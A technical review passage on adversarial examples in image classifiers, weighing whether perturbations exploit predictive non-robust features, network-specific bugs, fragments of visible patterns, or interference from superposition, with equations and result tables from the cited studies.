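Ilyas and colleagues argue that interpretability, the study of how networks reach their outputs, cannot produce explanations that are both faithful to a network and meaningful to people as long as the network relies on non-robust features. An explanation that mentions only ears and tails leaves out other features the network used, while a complete explanation includes patterns nobody can understand. Methods that smooth an explanation to make it easier to read may make it less faithful by removing features the network relied on. The researchers propose changing the training so that the network learns features people can recognise.

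The same applies to semantic clusters. When we call a group of embeddings "the trucks", we are in effect explaining why they cluster, and we would naturally cite wheels and cabs. In the two-feature example, that explanation would include $x_1$ but omit the feature that accounts for most of the distance between clusters.

In the Reddit discussion, one reader asked whether an explanation that was unfaithful 10% of the time might still be useful, and suggested that robust features contribute most of a network's accuracy. In reply, andrew_ilyas said the results don't settle whether robust or non-robust features matter more. Accuracy with robust features alone depends on the chosen budget, and non-robust features had more influence in the fixed-target experiment. The argument rules out a complete explanation in familiar terms. A partial one could still be useful to someone who knew how much it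 omitted, but these experiments provide no general way to measure that.

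## Perturbations that carry no predictive feature

The classifiers trained on wrong labels show that a standard attack changes patterns that help to recognise real photographs, but a perturbation may not need to change such patterns to work. In a comment published alongside those of Goh and Wallace in the online journal Distill, Nakkiran built perturbations that fool a network about as reliably as PGD, but a new network can learn almost nothing useful from them.

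### Fooling one network and not its copies

PGD follows the gradient, and the gradient can mix useful patterns with meaningless ones. If the search pushes a picture of a dog towards "plane", it may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes often appear against the sky. Nakkiran wanted to keep only the meaningless part. The target was a ResNet18, $f$, trained on CIFAR-10. Ten more networks of the same design, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$, learned the same task from different random starting weights. Each step of the search then combines two gradients:

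$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}-\alpha\left(\nabla_x L(f,x^{t},y_{\text{target}})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\nabla_x L(f_i,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

The first gradient moves $f$ towards the target class, and the second keeps the ten copies on the correct class $y$. If extra blue raises the plane score in all eleven networks, the two gradients push the amount of blue in opposite directions and largely cancel. The second gradient does not oppose changes that affect only $f$, so the search ends up using those.

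Nakkiran tested the results on a newly trained ResNet18 that was not among the ten, then repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which every car is labelled "bird". The table gives percentages. The last two columns show the accuracy of a classifier trained on the relabelled pictures when tested on ordinary images, scored against the correct labels and against labels shifted by one class.

| Perturbation | Fools $f$ | Gets the target class from a new network | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
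|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Non-transferring, 8/255 | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, length 2.5 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Non-transferring, length 2.5 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

The classifier trained on non-transferring perturbations learned from the visible objects and classified real cars as birds. That alone doesn't prove the perturbations had no predictive features, since the visible objects might have been easier to learn from. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with random targets, so that the visible objects barely predicted the label. The new classifier reached 11.3% accuracy, barely better than guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations.

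In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, the new classifier learned more from the faint perturbations than from the visible objects. Nakkiran's ordinary PGD at 8/255 (first row) gave the opposite result, so which of the two the classifier learns more from depends on the details of the attack.

### Vulnerability without hidden patterns

Nakkiran also made a dataset with no subtle predictive features. Every picture is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can tell black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by almost 0.9. But for a ResNet18 trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip the prediction on almost every test picture.

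The same network was still robust after a single pass through the data. Nakkiran's explanation is that to fit the wrong labels, the network must give opposite answers to nearly identical images, so its output has to change sharply with small changes in the image, and an attacker can exploit this sensitivity anywhere.

Nakkiran avoids Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature, calling it vacuous. For any robust feature, there is another function that matches it on every picture in the data but reverses just outside the data. Here, such a function could give the correct brightness as long as the noise stays within 0.1, and the opposite answer otherwise. It would count as a useful non-robust feature even though the only pattern it detects in the pictures is their brightness.

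### The reply

Engstrom and colleagues, replying for the original team, list "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they never meant to make. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Nakkiran's construction in their paper as a case their findings don't exclude. They claim that fixing such bugs, for example by reducing overfitting, would still leave networks vulnerable through features that predict the class.

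Engstrom and colleagues add that the result supports their link between transfer and features. Models learned nothing from perturbations chosen not to transfer, and the new point for these perturbations fell close to the trend line in the earlier plot of learning against transfer for five architectures.

The two sides therefore agree on nearly all the facts. In Nakkiran's summary, standard PGD finds features, while bugs are abundant if one looks for them. If both exist, a perturbation's success doesn't show which one it exploited, so researchers need a way to tell them apart in each case.

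### A score for each perturbation

Crawford and colleagues proposed such a method. They call a successful perturbation that adds or removes no predictive pattern an adversarial bug, and describe it as a blind spot of one particular set of weights. To identify bugs, they train four copies of the attacked network from other random seeds and average the copies' output probabilities. If $\tilde f$ is this average, the score is

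$$\mathrm{JS}_\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{JS}\left(\tilde f(x_{\text{source}}),\,\tilde f(x_{\text{perturbed}})\right)}{\rho}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The divisor ρ is the average distance between the copies' outputs for two ordinary pictures, one from the original and one from the new class. It corrects for the larger distances that confident networks generally give.

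Suppose the copies typically give a dog picture a 95% probability of "dog" and 5% of "truck", and the reverse for a truck picture. A perturbation that lowers "dog" to 90% scores about 0.10. One that leaves the copies evenly split between the two labels scores about 0.54, and one that lowers "dog" to 5% scores 1.

All the copies learned from the same photographs, so a pattern that predicts the class in those photographs should affect all of them. A score near 0 means the attacked network changed its answer while the copies hardly reacted, which suggests a quirk of that network. A score near 1 means the copies' outputs changed as much as if someone had replaced the dog with a truck. The score does not measure the direction of the change, so it can be close to 1 even if the attacked network answers "truck" and the copies all answer "frog".

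### Crops, flips and colour changes

If a perturbation contains a real feature of the class, it should survive the random changes that the network learned to ignore during training. Crawford and colleagues trained their networks with random flips, crops, rotations of up to two degrees and colour shifts, then applied the same changes to pictures perturbed with a budget of 16/255. Of the pictures made with ordinary PGD, 95.1% kept the target label. Of those made by Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% kept it, and 85.7% went back to their true label.

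This is good evidence that the two kinds of perturbation work differently, because Nakkiran's method does not involve crops or flips. But the search's opposing objectives might leave images in an unusually unstable position, which would make them fragile whether or not they contained a feature. The test also compares two extremes, so it provides less evidence about perturbations with intermediate scores.

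### How the mix changes with the budget

The next table shows results for a targeted 100-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10. "Low scores" is the percentage of successful perturbations that score below 0.10.

| Budget | Standard: robust accuracy | Standard: low scores | Adversarial training: robust accuracy | Adversarial training: low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5 | 64.3 | | |
| 3/255 | 3.7 | 39.6 | | |
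| 5/255 | 0.7 | 14.5 | 78.8 | 42.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 61.6 | 36.6 |
| 16/255 | | | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| 32/255 | | | 1.4 | 3.5 |

Under standard training, most of the smallest successful perturbations look like bugs, meaning that they carry no predictive feature, but almost none do once the perturbation budget reaches 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that changing a model's prediction through a bug often takes a smaller perturbation than doing so through a feature, and that gradient-based attacks tend to use features once the budget is large enough.

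The percentages cover only successful attacks, not all pictures. At 1/255, the standard network misclassified 33.5% of pictures, so bugs can account for at most about 22 in every 100 pictures. At 3/255 this limit rises to about 38, even though the percentage of low scores falls. At 5/255, the limit is about 9 in 100 pictures with adversarial training and 14 without it. Low scores make up a larger share of the successful attacks after adversarial training (42.8% against 14.5%), but far fewer attacks succeed. Adversarial training therefore appears to protect against both kinds of weakness.

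Despite the 0.2% result at 8/255, bugs can still exist at that budget. Nakkiran found one for 98.6% of pictures with the same limit on each pixel. PGD uses anything that raises the target score, including real features, so the table shows what this attack finds, which may differ from what the network is vulnerable to.

### Training for flatness

When Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around individual perturbed pictures, the bugs sat in narrow dips, while perturbations with high scores lay in regions about as broad as those around ordinary photographs. This led them to test sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly:

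$$\min_w\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert<\rho} L(w+\epsilon)$$

Here ρ limits the change to the weights. Adversarial training has the same form, but perturbs the picture instead. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that SAM makes networks somewhat robust without lowering accuracy on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, SAM raised accuracy under PGD at 1/255 from 37.9% to 56.4%. Adversarial training reached 81.8%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten points.

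Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to more robust features. In a simplified model with one robust feature and many non-robust ones, they prove that both methods increase the relative weight on the robust feature. However, SAM multiplies that weight by only about $1+\tfrac23\epsilon^2$, an increase of less than 1% for ε = 0.1.

The results of Crawford and colleagues support a different explanation. At 1/255, SAM reduced the share of successful perturbations with low scores from 64.3% to 27.8%, and the attack also succeeded less often. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the share at 3/255 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. They then measured how large a perturbation must be to change the features themselves, guiding the search with gradients from the copies so that it could not exploit quirks of the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.013 of the full pixel range (about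 3/255) for both standard training and SAM, and 0.051 (about 13/255) for adversarial training. SAM seems to remove bugs but leave the features as fragile as before, which would explain why it gives little protection at 3/255, where robust accuracy is 7.5%.

### Can copies share a quirk?

This reasoning assumes that copies share only real features. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail for some architectures and datasets, and that bugs and features probably lie on a continuum. Networks with the same architecture process pixels in the same way, so they might share a weakness unrelated to the photographs. The untrained copies of CaffeNet were also easy to steer.

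Architecture affects which perturbations networks share. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, attacked 69 ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy and recorded how often each one's perturbations fooled the others. The basic design, such as convolutional network or transformer, mattered most. The layer that first receives the pixels mattered about as much as other basic components. Networks with similar designs may have the same quirks, or they may learn the same real patterns while other designs learn different ones.

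*Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) reports that the adversarial directions of two networks with independent starting weights began to align after the first few training steps, before accuracy had improved. The networks might already have picked up crude differences between the classes, but their adversarial directions can evidently align before they learn features good enough to classify anything. This alignment may also depend on the training objective, since Li and colleagues found that perturbations transfer poorly between networks trained with different objectives.

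A low score can also mislead if the attacked network relies on a real pattern that its copies use less. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) perturbed CIFAR-10 images so that two networks would assign different wrong labels to the same image, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. For one pair, two ResNet-18s with the same starting weights, new classifiers trained on the perturbed images with the first network's wrong labels reached 50 to 54% accuracy on ordinary test images, and those trained with the second's reached about 59%. The targets were random, so some of this accuracy may come from visible features, but the result suggests that near-identical networks can weight the same hidden patterns differently.

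Whether a new network learns from a perturbation can depend on its architecture. In another of their results, where the attacked pair was a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, training on the labels aimed at the VGG-16 brought a new VGG-16 to 71.0% accuracy but a new ResNet-18 to only 10.2%. A failure to learn is therefore stronger evidence that a perturbation carries no predictive feature if it occurs across several architectures.

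If the group of copies also included other architectures, a high score would be stronger evidence of a real feature, but a low score would be weaker evidence of a quirk. A more direct check would be to sort ordinary PGD images by score, train new classifiers on each group, and test them on real photographs. A quirk would not help them recognise the photographs, even if every ResNet shared it.

### Moves that the copies do not share

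Suppose a perturbation moves an image of a dog into the truck cluster in one network, but the same image stays with the dogs in ten other versions of the network. Images of real trucks cluster together in all eleven. The perturbation therefore relies on something specific to the first network, and we learn little from it about why images of trucks cluster together.

A move that the copies do share is more informative. The jumps that Su and colleagues measured are probably shared, because the measurements used PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and Crawford and colleagues found hardly any bugs in a standard network with those settings. This evidence is indirect because the score compares output probabilities, and an embedding can move a long way within its class without changing them much.

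The question is more open for CLIP because Yang and Zhou used a ResNet-50, rather than a copy of CLIP, to look for traces of the target class. Settling it would require comparing several copies of CLIP trained from different random seeds.

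## Whether imperceptible features are shortcuts or pieces of visible patterns

If a perturbation fools many separately trained networks, it probably changes patterns that real photographs contain, but those patterns could be of very different kinds. Li and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that they are shortcuts, useful to networks trained one way and nearly useless to networks trained in other ways. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) that many are small parts of things people can see, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Both groups accept that a classifier can learn from pictures whose labels match only the perturbation.

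### Training without labels on the rebuilt pictures

Li and colleagues repeated the rebuilding experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. They used supervised networks (those trained on labels) to make a robust and a non-robust version of each dataset. As before, the robust images look like their guides, while the non-robust images still look like their starting images because the changes have a length of at most 0.5.

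They then trained encoders on each version in four ways. One was ordinary supervised training. The other three ignore labels:

- Contrastive learning gives two cropped and recoloured copies of one picture similar embeddings, and different pictures dissimilar ones.
- Masked-image modelling fills in hidden patches.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise that the experimenter has added.

Finally, they fitted a linear classifier to each frozen encoder's output and tested it on ordinary photographs. The relative usefulness of a set of features $g$ for a training method $T$ is

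$$\mathrm{RU}(g,T)=\frac{\text{accuracy after training with } T \text{ on the version containing } g}{\text{accuracy after training with } T \text{ on the original pictures}}$$

A method that reaches 80% with the original pictures and 40% with the non-robust version scores 0.5. The table gives the results Li and colleagues report.

| Training pictures | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
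|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues rate each kind of feature by its worst result. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score is 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. For Tiny-ImageNet they give 0.672 and 0.134, although the lowest entries in their table are 0.691 and 0.074. This mismatch doesn't affect the argument, because the gap between robust and non-robust features is wide either way.

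They conclude that non-robust features are not "real" and compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in the training pictures of one class so that a network learns to rely on it. The comparison is only partly apt, because a planted mark doesn't help with photographs that lack it, whereas these features helped supervised networks classify ordinary test photographs. The features therefore do predict the class, and the dispute is about how widely other networks can use them. "Largely useless" is also too strong for CIFAR-10. For an encoder that reaches 80% accuracy on ordinary pictures, a score of 0.307 would mean about 25% accuracy and 0.433 about 35%, compared with 10% for guessing.

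The comparison between the two versions is also uneven. A robust picture labelled "dog" visibly shows a dog, so almost any method can learn from it. A non-robust picture labelled "dog" might show a ship with a faint pattern on top. Supervised training strongly rewards detecting that pattern, since nothing else in the picture predicts the label, but masked-image modelling barely rewards it. If pixel values in a small CIFAR-10 picture typically differ from the average by a quarter of the full range, the squared differences add up to about 192. A perturbation of length 0.5 adds 0.25, which is less than a seven-hundredth of that. A network trained to minimise squared error could leave out the perturbation with almost no increase in error. The low scores may therefore partly reflect how faint the patterns are.

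### Features that belong to other training methods

All the features in that table came from supervised networks, so they may just be features that other methods don't use, while those methods have imperceptible features of their own. An appendix by Li and colleagues suggests this is the case. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 with each of the three label-free encoders and trained new networks on the results. The table below gives the networks' percentage accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

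| Encoder used for rebuilding | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 22.2 | 41.8 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Masked-image | 14.1 | 9.3 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| Diffusion | 12.5 | 9.9 | 18.3 | 39.4 |

Each method learned most from the features of an encoder trained in the same way. Li and colleagues take this as further evidence that non-robust features do not carry over between methods. It is also evidence that encoders trained without labels still have such features. Some of this accuracy may come from visible features, because the guides were random.

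Much of the table mixes the effects of training method and architecture. The masked-image encoder was a transformer and the diffusion model a U-Net, while the supervised and contrastive networks were both ResNet-18s. The fairest comparison is therefore in the first row, where supervised training reached 22.2% and contrastive training 41.8%. Faintness cannot easily explain this gap, since supervised training favors any pattern that predicts the labels. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the training method affects which faint patterns a network can use.

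Perturbations made for a supervised ResNet fooled supervised networks of other designs but mostly failed against a contrastive ResNet. Some of the difference comes from the goal of the attack. In one test on CIFAR-10, an attack on the contrastive training objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. Pushing the embedding away from its starting point lowered it to 33.2%, and attacking the class label directly lowered it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction between methods is not absolute. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also reports that different encoders give high importance to different regions of the same picture, so a perturbation made for one may miss the regions that are important to another.

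Encoders trained without labels are not much harder to fool than supervised ones when the attack is made for them. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared seven such encoders with a supervised one, all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. Averaged over several attacks, the seven lost between 46% and 57% of their accuracy, and the supervised network lost 55%. Three successive versions of one contrastive method, MoCo, lost 71%, 52% and 46%, so the details of training seem to matter more than the use of labels. We can't tell from these losses whether the attacks used predictive patterns or quirks of each network.

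### Small parts of visible things

Springer and colleagues distinguish three types of feature by what they respond to:

- Type A features are robust and respond to patterns people recognise, such as the shape of a whole dog.
- Type B features are non-robust and respond to small, predictive parts of such patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.
- Type C features are non-robust and respond to artefacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with the visible animal.

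An invisible change can reverse a feature that detects noses if the feature adds up weak signals from the whole picture. Suppose a feature measures how closely the brightness follows nose texture at every position in a 224 × 224 pixel photograph and sums the results. A real nose covering 400 pixels with a contrast of 50 brightness steps contributes 400 × 50 = 20,000. The same texture spread over all 50,176 pixels with a contrast of only 2 steps contributes about 100,000, and nobody would notice it. This feature responds to visible noses in ordinary photographs, but an attacker can also trigger it with a texture too faint to see.

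Springer and colleagues looked for such features by training classifiers on perturbed pictures with wrong labels, using both random and fixed targets, which should make the classifiers rely on non-robust features. They then tested the classifiers on CIFAR-10 test pictures rebuilt with an adversarially trained network, so that only that network's robust features should indicate the class. A classifier that detects noses should beat guessing on these pictures, because a rebuilt dog still has a nose, while one that detects dataset artefacts should fail.

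The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last three columns use networks trained to resist perturbations of length 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

| Classifier | Ordinary pictures | Rebuilt, standard network | Rebuilt, 1/16 | Rebuilt, 1/4 | Rebuilt, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 46.8 | 38.8 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 21.4 |
| Fixed targets | 21.9 | 31.8 | 11.1 | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| Standard training | 94.1 | 58.3 | 79.9 | 75.1 | 56.3 |

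With random targets, accuracy on the robust pictures was about twice the 10% expected from guessing, but visible features can contribute to that result. With fixed targets, visible features should push accuracy below 10%, as they did when Goh's linear model scored 6.8%. Scores of 11 to 14% therefore suggest that something else more than offset the misleading visible features. Springer and colleagues treat the scores as a lower bound on what type B features contribute. However, the scores are only slightly better than guessing, and the fixed-target classifier got only 21.9% of ordinary pictures right, half the figure that Ilyas and colleagues reported.

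A second test, on restricted ImageNet, gave 18% to 25% accuracy with fixed targets. Springer and colleagues compare this with 11.1% for guessing, but restricted ImageNet contains so many dogs that the comparison means little unless the test set was balanced across categories.

A classifier can also score above chance without any nose-like features. In the two-feature example used earlier to explain non-robust features, $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently within each class, so $x_2$ is a separate artefact and not a part of $x_1$. But adversarial training gave them nearly equal weights, so the network's robust feature is roughly $x_1+x_2$. Rebuilding a typical picture of the other class means raising this sum from −1.1 to 1.1. The gradient is the same for both measurements, so each rises by 1.1, and $x_2$ goes from −0.1 to 1.0, ten times its usual size. A classifier that used only $x_2$ would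 then classify the rebuilt picture correctly. The experiment therefore shows that robust and non-robust features respond to some of the same changes in a picture, but it can't show that the non-robust ones detect parts of an animal.

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging perturbations from several networks brings out recognisable shapes, in one case a frog. According to the paper, a single perturbation contains only fragments of the shape, under a lot of noise. However, some of the shapes were inverted copies of what the original picture showed. Adding an inverted frog partly cancels the visible one, so the perturbation is evidence about the features the picture had, and less about those that mark its new class. In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021), Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues also found patterns that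 people could interpret, using an attack they had adapted to bring such patterns out.

### Why slightly robust networks transfer best

In the last row of the table, a standard network surprisingly recognised more of the pictures rebuilt with a slightly robust network (79.9%) than of those rebuilt with another standard network (58.3%). Recognition peaked at 83.7% for pictures rebuilt with a network trained to resist perturbations of length 1/32, a typical change of about a seventh of one brightness step. Springer and colleagues infer that networks share more of their robust features than of their non-robust ones.

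If so, perturbations made for a slightly robust network should fool other networks more often. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon tested this in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They perturbed each photograph towards a chosen class, using ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training and the same loss function throughout. The table gives the percentage of photographs that three other networks assigned to the chosen class.

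| ResNet-50 used for the attack | VGG16 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.0 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Trained to resist a length of 0.1 | 78.8 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| Trained to resist a length of 1 | 62.4 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

VGG16 is a convolutional network like the ResNets, while ViT and this version of CLIP are transformers. The CLIP column is also relevant to the claim that non-robust features are specific to one training method. CLIP learned from captions, but a perturbation made for a supervised network still changed its prediction to the chosen class about a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues tested transfer only from standard networks, which may have exaggerated how much these features differ between training methods.

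Springer and colleagues also used representation matching to test whether the whole embedding moves in a second network. They altered 990 photographs to match each of ten guide images in a ResNet-50, then compared the embeddings of the altered photographs and the guides in other networks. In VGG16, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 when the ResNet-50 was a standard one, 0.53 when it resisted perturbations of length 0.1, and 0.33 again when it resisted perturbations of length 5. In CLIP, the similarity rose only from 0.53 to 0.61, and it is hard to know how far the embeddings had moved without a figure for unrelated photographs. Still, matching against a standard network generally had little effect on the embeddings in other networks, which fits the weak transfer that Sabour and colleagues saw.

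Springer and colleagues suggest that attacks on very robust networks transfer less well because these networks ignore many features that standard networks use, so the attacks don't change those features. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) instead explains this by a trade-off between how smooth the attacked network is and how similar its gradients are to those of other networks. It also reports good transfer from networks trained with SAM and a penalty on large gradients. This fits the finding by Crawford and colleagues that SAM removes quirks specific to one network. A little adversarial training may do the same, so that the search for a perturbation has to use patterns other networks share. Attacks would then transfer well whether those patterns were noses or dataset artefacts.

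### Fine detail in unaltered photographs

A free-standing artefact should still mislead a network when moved to another picture, while part of a visible pattern might work only in its proper place. *Natural Jammers* tests this with 2,140 ImageNet photographs that a standard ResNet-50 got wrong and a robust one got right. Removing the fine detail corrected the standard network's answer for 31.8% of them, but adding that detail to other photographs transferred the wrong label in only 0.17% of cases.

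This favours the idea that fine detail works together with the visible structure around it, but the test was hard because both networks had classified the receiving photographs correctly and those photographs kept all of their own coarse content. Many of the 2,140 may also have been borderline cases. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 of them out of the group and 873 new photographs in, which suggests that almost any small edit could change the answer.

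A network can respond to an artificial pattern regardless of what the picture shows, even if the fine detail of real photographs rarely has such an independent effect. Çağatan and colleagues also tested universal perturbations, which add the same pattern to every image, and these cut the supervised network's accuracy by half.

In medicine, non-robust features behave like shortcuts in that they stop working when conditions change. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* tested networks on images with added blur, noise, compression or altered contrast. Classifiers trained only on non-robust features fell to just above chance on four of the five datasets. On PathMNIST, one of the five, an ordinary network fell from 88.6% to 24.9%, and an adversarially trained one from 76.1% to 45.8%. But such losses would be expected under either view, because blur would remove the texture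 of a nose as well as an artefact.

### What each view implies for a cluster

If Li and colleagues are right, a supervised network and a contrastive encoder could group the same dog photographs together for partly different reasons. Each would rely on some patterns that people can't see and that the other doesn't use, even though both clusters would look like the human category "dog".

Springer and colleagues' view implies that the network clusters images by features people can see, but detects those features in a brittle way. Noses and whiskers would largely explain why ordinary dog photographs cluster together, though much less than a real nose can trigger the same features. A perturbed truck could join the dog cluster because the network responds to a faint nose texture spread over the image as it would to a real nose.

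The two views are compatible, because one is about which networks use a pattern and the other is about where the pattern comes from. Supervised training might pick up the colour and texture of dogs' noses, while contrastive training, which recolours and crops its pictures, learns to ignore them. Such a feature would be both a shortcut used by one training method and a visible part of the dog. A more direct test would be to cover the noses in ordinary photographs of dogs and measure how much less accurately a classifier trained only on non-robust features recognises the dogs. If the classifier relied on artefacts elsewhere in the picture, covering the noses should make little difference.

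## Interference between features that share dimensions

An encoder could be easy to fool even if all its features respond to things people can see. Suppose it has features for wheels, fur, grass and thousands of other visible things, but only a few hundred dimensions to store them. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so raising one feature also changes the readings of others. Researchers call this superposition. An attacker who slightly raises many unrelated features can make these side effects add up until the encoder registers wheels in a picture of a dog. The picture could then move toward the truck cluster even if that cluster depends entirely on visible features, because the weakness is in how the encoder stores them.

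### Reading one feature among many

Let $a_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in a picture and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1. The embedding is the sum $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. A later layer can read feature $j$ by projecting the embedding onto its direction:

$$v_j^{\top}h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^{\top}v_i)$$

The first term is the real strength of feature $j$. The rest is interference, to which every other feature contributes in proportion to its overlap with feature $j$. The overlap $v_j^{\top}v_i$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is zero when they are perpendicular.

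Some overlap is unavoidable in common networks. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from an embedding of 512 numbers, and at most 512 directions can be at right angles to each other in 512 dimensions. The vision transformer they trained also has this problem within its layers. In each layer, 1,536 neurons add their outputs to the same 384 dimensions, so the outputs can't all be at right angles even if every neuron responds to only one thing.

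Interference does little harm on ordinary pictures because most features are absent from any given picture. Suppose 1,000 features each overlap the wheel feature by 0.05, an angle of about 87 degrees. If a picture of a dog contains five of them at strength 1, they add 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 to the wheel reading. The network can subtract a fixed 0.3 from every wheel reading and replace negative results with zero. This removes the false signal and still leaves 0.7 for a real wheel of strength 1.

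An attacker can instead raise all 1,000 features by 0.02, a fiftieth of their full strength. Together they add 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1.0, as much as a real wheel at full strength, while the whole change has length $0.02\sqrt{1000}\approx0.63$. If the changes had random signs, their typical effect would be only about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to pixel values.

The length of 0.63 applies to the list of feature strengths, but the embedding moves by at least 1.0 because the wheel reading is one of its components. The example also assumes that a faint change to the pixels can raise all these features together.

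The attacker can raise the wheel feature directly as well as exploit its overlap with other features. Without overlap, a change of length 0.63 could add 0.63 to the reading. With overlap, the best change of that length raises each feature in proportion to its overlap with the wheel feature, and adds $0.63\sqrt{1+1000\times0.05^2}\approx1.18$. Superposition therefore nearly doubles the attack's effect in this example. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the effect compounds in a deep network because false readings in one layer become inputs to the next.

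### Toy models with known features

Nobody has a complete list of a real encoder's features, so most direct tests use small artificial models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard one in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its input $x$ is a list of feature strengths, most of them zero. The model compresses the list into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

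ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the bias $b$ can subtract a fixed amount from each reading. If every feature is usually present, the model gives a few features their own dimensions and leaves out the rest. As features become rarer, it stores more of them, at overlapping angles. Elhage and colleagues attacked the model with changes a tenth as long as the average input. The damage more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much this explains about adversarial examples in practice.

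Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models, varying how often each feature occurred, and found that models with more superposition were more vulnerable. With the original attack, the correlation was about 0.99. With a gradient attack, the trend was the same, except that vulnerability dipped when the features were arranged in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

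Gorton and Lewis also tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition. Models trained on a mixture of ordinary and perturbed inputs stored fewer features per dimension, and in one comparison the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one. The robust models often resisted attack better than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others, even with the same number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues had also seen adversarial training reduce superposition, but removing it completely required perturbations 80% as long as the input.

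The close correlation in the toy model follows partly from arithmetic, because more features per dimension must make this kind of model more sensitive. If 100 directions of length 1 spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps of any one direction with all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. By the same calculation as for the wheel feature, the best attack on one reading is then $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ times as strong as it would be without overlap, before the bias and ReLU take effect. The correlation confirms the mechanism but does not measure how much of a photograph encoder's vulnerability comes from it.

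### Predicting the perturbation

Stevinson and colleagues gave a linear network a classification task. Each input number is evidence for exactly one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the inputs into $m$ dimensions with weights $W_e$, then scores each of $k$ classes, where $k$ is larger than $m$. The direction $w_c$ gives the score for class $c$.

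A change $\delta$ to the input moves the embedding by $W_e\delta$. This changes the gap between the target class $t$ and the source class $s$ by $(w_t-w_s)^{\top}W_e\delta$. For a fixed length $\epsilon$, the gap grows most when $\delta$ points in the same direction as the vector that multiplies it:

$$\delta^{*}=\epsilon\,\frac{W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)}{\lVert W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)\rVert}$$

In the trained networks, the inputs for each class had nearly the same direction as the class's score. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for every class, including classes other than $s$ and $t$, in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps $w_t-w_s$.

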